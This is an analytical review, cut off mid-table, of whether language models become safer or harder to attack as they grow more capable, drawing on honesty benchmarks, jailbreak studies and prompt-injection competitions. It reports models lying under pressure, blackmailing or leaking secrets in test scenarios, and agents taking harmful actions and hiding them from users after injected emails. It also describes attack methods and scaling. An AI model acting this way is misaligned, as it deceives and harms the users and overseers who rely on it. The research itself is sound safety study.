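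### The case that trustworthiness and usefulness rise together

Results from an earlier benchmark, TrustLLM, seemed more encouraging. It tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets covering six aspects of trustworthiness, and the more useful models were generally more trustworthy, according to the summary in *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024). *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) repeats this finding and argues that developers shouldn't sacrifice trustworthiness for usefulness, or usefulness for trustworthiness.

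This conflicts less with Ren and colleagues' results than it seems to. The summary's examples of tasks that correlate with trustworthiness are classifying stereotypes and drawing inferences from sentences. Both tasks have right answers, and scores on ANLI, which also tests inference, are among those that rise most steeply with ability. An overall trustworthiness score that includes many such tasks will also rise with ability, even if resistance to attack doesn't.

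TrustLLM also found that proprietary models generally did better than open ones. In 2024 the leading proprietary models were mostly more capable, but their developers had probably put more work into safety too. That extra work, rather than ability, could explain a positive correlation between ability and safety scores. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) offers some evidence against an automatic link. It found that training models on general human preferences often made them worse on measures of toxicity, bias, ethics, truthfulness or privacy.

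### Separating honesty from accuracy

A model can say something false because it is mistaken or because it is lying, and TruthfulQA doesn't distinguish between the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that does, defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made with the intent that someone will accept it as true.

The test first asks the model a factual question neutrally, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It repeats the question three times, adds indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. It then puts the model in a situation where telling the truth conflicts with another goal, such as promoting a client. Finally, a language model judge extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. Honesty depends on whether the model's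 statement under pressure matches its belief, and accuracy depends on whether that belief matches the facts.

Across 27 models from five families, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (correlation 0.873), while honesty tended to fall (−0.599). Among leading models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

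The automated labels were fairly reliable, agreeing with human labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

The negative correlation is less certain than the contrast between honesty and accuracy. The benchmark counts a false statement as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief of the model, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small and a large model both lie in half the cases where they have a consistent belief. If the small model has one in 60% of cases and the large model in 90%, their measured lie rates will be 30% and 45%. The large model will look less honest even though both respond to pressure in the same way. This effect could explain part of the fall in honesty, but it wouldn't explain why honesty doesn't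 rise with accuracy.

### What newer models add

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent check on the older results. It compares general ability, measured with MMLU and GPQA, with three other results for models mostly released in 2024 and 2025: success on multi-step customer service tasks, safety under three published jailbreak templates, and how often models avoided blackmailing someone or leaking secrets when a fictional scenario made it possible.

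| Result | Correlation with general ability, first panel | Correlation, expanded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Jailbreak safety | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |

Ability predicts success at ordinary tasks much better than it predicts either kind of safety. On the first panel, more capable models seemed clearly more prone to blackmail and leaks, but on the expanded panel of 40 models the relationship is too weak to distinguish from zero. The jailbreak correlation is now just large enough to be significant. Neither change is itself statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The jailbreak templates date from 2023, so newer models could have been trained to resist them.

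After adjustment for general ability, a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking ranks and more than half of the variation in the jailbreak ranks. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Wang, Han and colleagues also found a result that closely parallels the calibration one on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models classify records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A score that credits correct verdicts on both safe and unsafe records correlates with MMLU at 0.71, but the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe correlates at only 0.16. R-Judge's official score, F1, correlates at 0.76, but a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get an F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models. Whether the same answers suggest that safety rises with general ability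 can therefore depend on which score is used.

In most other recent tests, safety has little connection with general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone AI agents are to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but was among the least safe models, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most models rated above it.

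*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) extends the comparison to this year's models, using scenarios about human rights. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, the benchmark's capability score rose by 0.71 points and its average harm score, on which higher is safer, fell by 0.09. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, capability rose by 0.61 and the harm score by 0.11. These comparisons are between single models and use the benchmark's own capability score, so they can't establish a general rule, but they show no sign that safety has risen along with ability in the latest models.

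### Is there one kind of safety?

Safety tests agree with one another less than general benchmarks do, which makes all these correlations harder to interpret. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated how 134 models did on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors behind the results. A single factor explained 47% of the variance, compared with 75% for the general benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*.

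Three factors, labeled refusal strictness, truthfulness, and contextual harm, raised the figure for safety to 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so how readily a model refuses harmful requests is almost no help in predicting its results on the truthfulness tests.

The refusal factor also contains a trade-off. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless requests. Models that refuse more of everything do better on the first two and worse on the third, so if developers made more capable models stricter, the average of the three scores could stay flat.

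The factor names may not accurately describe what the factors measure. Do-Not-Answer mostly tests refusal, but it is in the truthfulness group with TruthfulQA. The groups also match how the benchmarks were scored. All four tests in the refusal group use language models as judges, the two contextual harm tests look for particular strings of text, and the two truthfulness tests use smaller specialised scoring models. Some of the separation between factors could therefore come from the scoring methods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also say that they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

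Their study included no general benchmarks, so it doesn't show which of the factors rise with ability. Ren and colleagues' older results suggest that truthfulness would rise and refusal strictness would not, but nobody has yet tested this by running a broad set of safety and general benchmarks on the same large group of current models.

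## Are more capable recent models harder to attack?

More capable models seem slightly harder to attack on average, but the link is so weak that it may not exist. Which company made a model matters much more. The best evidence comes from two public competitions in which people attacked AI agents for prize money and could adapt their attacks as they went.

### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long competition that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models from eight developers to break their rules. Each model acted as an agent in 44 scenarios, including one as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

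Gray Swan reports attack success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models. The paper also reports an average of 12.7% over all attacks, which is higher than the rate for any single model and so must come from a different way of counting attempts. By that count, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct requests in the chat 5.7%.

To compare models on the same attacks, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Models with higher scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, resisted somewhat better, but there were so many exceptions that the researchers describe the link as "minimal to no consistent correlation". OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on general benchmarks, without a matching gain in robustness.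 Newer models weren't clearly harder to attack either.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports an R² of 0.097 for this link, so GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute calculated this from the same competition, so it is not independent evidence. Zou and colleagues describe a negative relationship between GPQA scores and attack success, so taking the square root of R² gives a correlation of about −0.31.

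### The prompt-injection competition

A second Gray Swan competition, in late 2025, tested newer models on indirect prompt injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. The attacker controlled one piece of material that the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker's marketing email has to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

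In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply hid this from the user. In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

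The 17-fold gap between these two models reflects both how often each took the harmful action and how often its reply then hid the action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply counted as hiding it in about 53% of those cases, for a combined rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply counted as hiding the action only 23.7% of the time after taking it, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was therefore roughly eight times as likely to take the harmful action. The rest of the gap comes from Gemini hiding the action more often once it had taken it.

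These rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Attackers could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and Gray Swan asked developers to switch off any extra filters around their models.

### What a correlation of −0.31 leaves open

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and found a correlation of −0.31 with a p-value of 0.3. The negative sign means that more capable models were harder to attack. (Ren and colleagues' capabilities correlations use the opposite sign convention.)

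A 95% confidence interval shows how little 13 models can settle. Correlations can't go beyond −1 or 1, so their sampling errors are lopsided, and the usual method first converts r to a scale where the errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

Here z is −0.32, and its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.316 for 13 models. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.94 to 0.30, which converts back to correlations from about −0.74 to 0.29.

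At the lower end of the range, more capable models would be harder to attack, and capability would account for more than half of the variation in attack success. That link would be as strong as the one between two typical general benchmarks, for which Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73. At the upper end, more capable models would be slightly easier to attack. The competition's results therefore make it unlikely that more capable models are much easier to attack, but they are compatible with almost any other relationship.

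The p-value of 0.3 doesn't show that ability and robustness are unrelated. If the true correlation were −0.31, a study of 13 models would find a statistically significant result only about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 80 models.

The correlation in the 2025 competition was also about −0.31. If that figure covers all 19 models on the replayed attacks, the interval is −0.67 to 0.17. Pooling the two competitions gives a narrower interval of −0.61 to 0.06. The pooled interval should be wider, because pooling treats the two sets of models as independent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is in both and most of the others come from the same few developers.

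*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a test by a separate academic group, planted 56 attacks in files and other material that agents would meet while working at a command line. Here too, attacks succeeded somewhat less often against models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (the correlation was −0.28). But the chart of these results leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable of the 19 models. It also includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, only because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. That probably makes the link look stronger than it is.

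These three correlations are all close to 0.3 when the sign is reversed so that higher means safer. The correlation was 0.34 in the expanded panel of Wang, Han and colleagues' jailbreak study. Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier on three jailbreak sets and found correlations of −0.28 to −0.43. The relationship may have changed direction as developers have trained newer models against attacks. However, the studies used different kinds of attack, and most of the individual correlations are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

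### Trends that disappear across developers

Among the Claude models in the prompt-injection competition, the more capable ones were harder to attack. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and harder to attack than its Nova 1 Premier.

Three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, so the Claude result is only suggestive. Part of the gap also comes from what the models told users. By the calculation used for Gemini, the harmful action itself happened in roughly 2.1% of attempts on Opus, 2.7% on Sonnet and 3.1% on Haiku. The order is the same, but Haiku's rate is about one and a half times Opus's, down from more than two and a half times.

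A trend within each model family can vanish when you combine the families. In the invented example below, Developer P works hard to make its models resist attacks and Developer Q doesn't, but Q's models are more capable.

| Model | General score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| P small | 60 | 7% |
| P medium | 70 | 4% |
| P large | 80 | 1% |
| Q small | 70 | 15% |
| Q medium | 80 | 12% |
| Q large | 90 | 9% |

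Within each family, every 10 points of general ability cut the success rate by 3 percentage points, and the correlation is −1. Across all six models it is exactly zero. The top half of the formula for Pearson's r splits into a part from within families and a part from between them:

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = Σ(x − x̄_f)(y − ȳ_f) + Σ n_f (x̄_f − x̄)(ȳ_f − ȳ).

x is the general score, y is the attack success rate, x̄_f and ȳ_f are the averages for family f, and n_f is the number of models in that family. The first sum on the right runs over models and is −120 in the example, and the second runs over families and is +120. Combining groups can hide or reverse a trend that exists in each of them, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

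A customer who upgrades from P medium to P large gets a more capable model that is also harder to attack. Switching from P large to Q large increases capability again, but attacks then succeed nine times as often.

The real competition showed similar differences between developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability. However, the competition allowed few comparisons within a family, because six of the nine developers entered only one model.

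Combining model families can also create a trend. If the company that trained hardest against attacks also had the most capable models, the overall correlation would be negative even if ability made no difference within any family. So −0.31 could overstate the effect of ability as easily as understate it. A trend within a family doesn't prove that ability causes robustness either, since a developer may put more safety training into its flagship than into its cheaper models.

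The within-family trend also has clear exceptions. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, with the newer GPT-5.4 in between at 12.6%. The larger model was harder to attack in the Llama and Gemma families. Among the Qwen models the order was reversed, and the rate rose from 10.4% for the smallest to 25.7% for the largest. (The smallest Qwen model was also from a newer generation, so size may not be the reason.)

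### The same 2,679 attacks on every model

In a live competition, every model faces different attacks. To compare the models more fairly, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two more. Models without image support faced 2,449 of them.

The order of the models partly changed on the replayed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the live competition, failed on 45% of them, fewer than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Opus 4.5 was still the strongest, failing on 2.5%. The Claude models as a group remained ahead of Grok 4 and the GPT models, and the open models and Nova were generally weaker. Failure rates were much higher than in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model.

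Gemini was much easier to attack than the other models in the live competition, largely because of computer-use scenarios, where the agent works through screenshots and mouse clicks. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios and 8.9% of the time when it used ordinary software tools. Without the computer-use scenarios, it would still have been the easiest model to attack, but by a much smaller margin.

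Replaying attacks removes differences in effort but introduces another bias. Of the attacks replayed, 344 had originally beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 had beaten Opus 4.5, so most of the set consists of attacks that were good enough to beat weak models. The 44 that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

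The researchers also tested each model on attacks that had already worked against it. Opus failed on about 67 of the 2,679 attacks in the set. At least half of the 44 that had worked against it before worked again, which accounts for about a third of its failures.

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, failed on only 16% of the attacks, far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this difference is probably a real improvement, but hundreds of the attacks came from people who had adapted them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had yet had the chance to adapt any to Gemini 3 Pro. A new model has this advantage in any test with fixed attacks.

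### Effort, thinking and borrowed scores

Attackers in the live competition chose where to spend their time, and the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One template worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person submitted all 63 attacks based on it. A model's measured rate can therefore depend on whether a skilled attacker happened to find an attack that worked on it. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could also raise a weak model's rate by reusing a successful attack with a few words changed.

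Uneven effort probably doesn't explain the whole ranking. The site gave the models random names, so participants couldn't deliberately target a particular company's models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and attacks didn't clearly succeed more often against the models with more attackers. The ranking also stayed largely stable throughout the competition. The 2025 competition was more exposed to uneven effort in the case of OpenAI's o3, which joined late, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models.

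Of the 13 models, only Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 ran with thinking on, meaning that they wrote out extended reasoning before acting. Haiku's results are therefore not directly comparable with those of Opus and Sonnet, which ran with thinking off. Kimi K2 was harder to attack with thinking on (30% against 35% with it off in the replay). If thinking also made Haiku harder to attack, the true gap between it and the larger Claude models would be wider than the measured one.

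The GPQA scores came from outside the competition, mostly from Epoch AI. If a model ran without thinking in the competition but its GPQA score came from a run with thinking, the score would overstate the ability it had in the competition. Mismatches like this add noise, which would tend to weaken the correlation.

The companies involved also had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, whose models performed best, proposed the competition. Gray Swan ran it and wrote the paper with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

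### Models released in 2026

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists later rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Anthropic tested newer models, both its own and competitors', on a Gray Swan benchmark for the July 2026 launch of Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the attack success rates. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of 15 attempts works.

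| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The gap between developers again stands out, with every Claude model below 6% and every other model above 16%. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable version, Sol, is the hardest to attack. From one generation to the next, the rate fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

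These are one company's figures for its own models and its rivals', so they deserve less weight than an outside test. Developers that took part in the first prompt-injection competition received the successful attacks on their own models. A company that trained on those attacks could score higher on a benchmark of similar attacks without becoming equally robust to new ones.

Results for the same model from different tests are hard to compare. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the live competition and 2.5% in the replay. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan benchmark, on which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time and the rate reached 63% with 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment,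 or 2.09% with extra safeguards. The 7.03% rate is higher than the 5.5% in the table, even though the table's figure is for 15 attempts.

The software around a model also affects whether attacks succeed. When Nguyen and colleagues reran 456 successful attacks on the same models inside two commercial-style coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again.

Independent results for newer models show smaller gaps between developers. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with the user's task, on models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.1% against its successor, Sonnet 4.5, which fits the pattern of improvement within a family. But the rate was 12.9% for GLM-5 and 17.4% for Kimi K2.5, so Sonnet 4.5 had only a small lead over GLM-5. In the first prompt-injection competition, attackers had succeeded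 against Sonnet 4.5 only 1.0% of the time.

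## Why does a good average score say little about the worst case?

An average score measures how often a model fails on the inputs its testers chose. An attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, and a model can have many of these with almost no effect on its benchmark score. They can be harder to find in a more capable model, but how much harder depends on the attacker.

### Failures too rare to see

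Suppose one model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and another on 1 in 100,000. Their true average scores are 99.9% and 99.999%, but both will usually score 100% on a 200-item test.

| Model | Failure rate | Chance that a 200-item test shows no failure | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries | In 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Second | 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 1% | 63% |

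The test misses a hundredfold difference that matters a great deal to someone with 1,000 tries but much less to someone with 100,000, who will probably break the second model too.

These figures assume that the attacker draws prompts at random, which is the weakest kind of search. A real attacker can learn from near misses. For example, a prompt might cause a failure only if it has three particular features, each of which appears independently in 1% of random prompts. One random prompt in a million would then have all three. But if the attacker can tell from the model's responses when one feature is right, they can find the features one at a time, in about 100 tries each, or 300 in all. The failure rate on random prompts is one in a million either way, so a developer can't tell from it whether an attacker will need a million tries or 300.

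Rare failures matter even without an attacker, because popular models answer so many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response, then used these estimates to forecast the riskiest query in a set up to 900 times as large. Typical queries predicted the riskiest one poorly. Forecasts from a curve fitted to all the test queries were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for forecasts extrapolated from only the ten riskiest.

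The tests used Claude models from 2024. They also assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries, but an attacker has no reason to stick to that source.

### Why repeated tries aren't independent

Attackers often try the same harmful request many times, and some requests are much harder for them than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) models this by giving each request its own hidden success rate. Tries at a request are independent only if its rate is known. Because the rate is hidden, each failure is evidence that the request is one of the hard ones.

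The same average success rate can lead to very different results over repeated attempts, depending on how success varies between requests. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the rest, so that it succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries. After 1,000 tries at every request, the attacker will have succeeded on about 10% of them. If every request had the average rate, the figure would be 63%.

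Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out the general case. If p is the success rate for one request, the share of requests still unbroken after k tries is the average of

(1 − p)^k

over all requests. When every p is 50%, only 0.2% of requests survive nine tries. When the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average p is still 50%, but the surviving share is 1/(k + 1), so 10% survive nine tries and 1% survive 99. For any single request the chance of survival shrinks exponentially, but the average shrinks far more slowly because the hardest requests hold out. In general, if the number of requests with success rates near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is small, the surviving share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b), which is a power law.

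The researchers found roughly this pattern in earlier data from 159 HarmBench requests and several models of 2024. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attacks on it eventually succeeded on every request, so no very hard ones slowed the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows a clean power law, and attributes a reported speed-up at large numbers of tries to the limited size of the datasets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the curve has to become exponential. Extrapolating from success over 100 tries to success over 100,000 is therefore risky.

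An attacker who learns from earlier tries has the opposite effect, because later tries are more likely to succeed. The formula for independent tries can therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of a successful attack, and we can't tell which from the failure rate alone.

Results also depend on how reliable an attack has to be. An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure matters to someone who needs a single harmful answer, while *The Great Pretender* focuses on the second.

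### What training leaves open

Ordinary test questions mostly resemble the material that developers train on. Training can determine how a model behaves on such questions without determining how it behaves on unusual ones, which attackers are likely to try.

In the classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting values of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from the same dataset, MNLI.

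The researchers then tried HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks for matching words will conclude that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Checking for matching words works well enough on MNLI that a model can do this and still score well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later analysis, reports that one group of the 100 models made some use of grammar and the rest relied on something close to a list of words.

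Some failures on HANS weren't due to luck. None of the 100 models got more than 4% right on passive sentences, where "the student was stopped by the doctor" doesn't mean that the student stopped the doctor, so training another copy wouldn't have helped.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the broader problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. Nothing in the process favours one of them over another, so their behaviour on other data can depend on something as arbitrary as a random seed.

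The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs correlated only weakly with accuracy on corrupted ones, and the 95% confidence interval for every correlation included zero.

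Ordinary accuracy can still be a guide to robustness when models differ widely in ability, even if it can't identify the fragile model among several equally accurate ones. The 50 copies were almost equally accurate, so their accuracy varied too little to show much correlation with robustness. A larger classifier in the same study did far better than the smaller one on both ordinary photographs, where it got 86.2% right, and pixelated ones, where it got 55.5% right.

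The direct evidence on how much safety varies between training runs comes from much smaller models, because nobody is likely to train a leading chat model 50 times to measure it. Developers also narrow the gap between average and worst-case behavior by training chat models on harmful requests and known attacks, but this can only cover attacks that someone has thought of. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained spam filters built on language models to resist text that an attacker adds at the end of a message. The training didn't reliably protect models of any size when the attacker put the text at the beginning instead.

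### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The argument from underspecification is that good average performance doesn't guarantee robustness. A stronger argument, from image recognition, is that the two can conflict.

Suppose a classifier can tell cats from dogs by fur texture, which gives the right answer 98% of the time, or by the animal's shape, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. An attacker can alter the texture without anyone noticing but can't alter the shape. A classifier that uses texture scores 98% on ordinary images and 0% under attack, while one that uses shape scores 90% on both. If these are the only two features available, making the classifier robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by eight percentage points.

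The standard defence, adversarial training, changes the goal of training accordingly. Ordinary training minimises the average error over examples,

E[L(f(x), y)],

where f(x) is the model's answer to input x, y is the right answer, and L measures the error. Adversarial training minimises

E[max_t L(f(t(x)), y)],

where t is any change the attacker may make without altering the right answer. The average is now over the worst version of each example, and the best model for this goal may not be the best for the first. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, say that efforts to make models more robust often do lower their performance on ordinary inputs. The cost can be small, though. They cite a large adversarially trained classifier that gets 83.9% of ordinary images right and 71% of attacked ones. That is only slightly below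 the 86.2% of D'Amour and colleagues' larger classifier, which had no such training (the two differ in other ways too).

The trade-off also depends on the fragile cue containing information that the robust ones lack. If shape had also been right 98% of the time, the classifier could have been robust without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues similarly argue that when underspecified training can produce equally accurate models that differ in robustness, favouring the robust ones need not reduce accuracy.

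There is less reason to expect a trade-off in language models. When Howe and colleagues trained language models against attacks, accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or rose. Their main tests were classification tasks such as detecting spam, so this is only indirect evidence about chat models. A chat model's robustness also consists largely of refusing harmful requests, and MMLU has almost no questions that a model should refuse. A model can therefore become much stricter about harmful requests without lowering its MMLU score. If the added strictness makes the model less useful, it is more likely to do so by making it refuse harmless requests.

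### The same model against different attackers

A model's score on an ordinary benchmark depends on the model and the questions. The success rate of attacks on the model also depends on the attacker, so this rate can rise without any change to the model.

Howe and colleagues varied the model's size, the amount of adversarial training, and the attacker's computing power. Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about 50 times smaller. Adversarial training protected models much more consistently than size did. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

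However, attack success also rose steadily with the attacker's computing power. If the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate without doubling theirs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders of very large models might eventually gain the advantage, but the largest model in these experiments had only about 12 billion parameters.

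In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied the attacker's general ability instead. They removed the safety training that would have made 22 language models refuse, then used those models to attack 29 targets. They tested each of the more than 600 pairs on 50 HarmBench requests, using four automated attack methods with up to 25 tries per request. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break.

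The researchers measure ability with MMLU-Pro and define the gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t as

δ = ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[t/(1 − t)].

Their typical curve across targets is

attack success rate = σ(1.73δ − 0.79),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the model of ability and propensity. When attacker and target are equally capable, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 80% on MMLU-Pro and the target 62%, it gives 68%. Swap the two and the rate drops to 9%. So the release of a better attacker can make an existing model much less safe, and a safety test that uses weak attackers will flatter strong models.

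There are several problems with this evidence that ability protects a model. The closest fit between the targets' ability and their robustness, an R² of 0.83, leaves out four early Llama models that were much harder to attack than their ability predicts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training explains this robustness, and note that the Llama 2 models also tend to refuse harmless requests. The most capable targets came from companies that may have put more work into safety, which could also explain part of the trend. The result also conflicts with that of Ren and colleagues, who found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack, although Panfilov and colleagues describe the two results as consistent.

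Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers will become less effective once models overtake them. They represent a human by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, and by their formula such a person would succeed 11% of the time against a model that scores 95%. But multiple-choice questions are a crude measure of skill at breaking models. People also learn from one attack to the next and share what works, which the four automated methods don't capture. The curve also shifts when someone invents a better attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

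### Can more reasoning make a model safer?

The best evidence that ability itself improves robustness comes from OpenAI. Zaremba and colleagues varied how much computing power two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used to reason before answering. This is a cleaner test than comparing different models, because the model and its safety training stay the same. The researchers did no adversarial training on these tasks and did not warn the models about the attacks.

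In one set of experiments, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. When the model reasoned for long enough, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero. Longer reasoning also made hidden instructions on web pages much less effective. A model that reasons for longer has more chance to work out which instructions it should follow. Reasoning also improves its ordinary answers, so there is no sign in these experiments of the trade-off found in image recognition.

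Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They stopped once they had 20 successful attacks at each level, then tried those attacks on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
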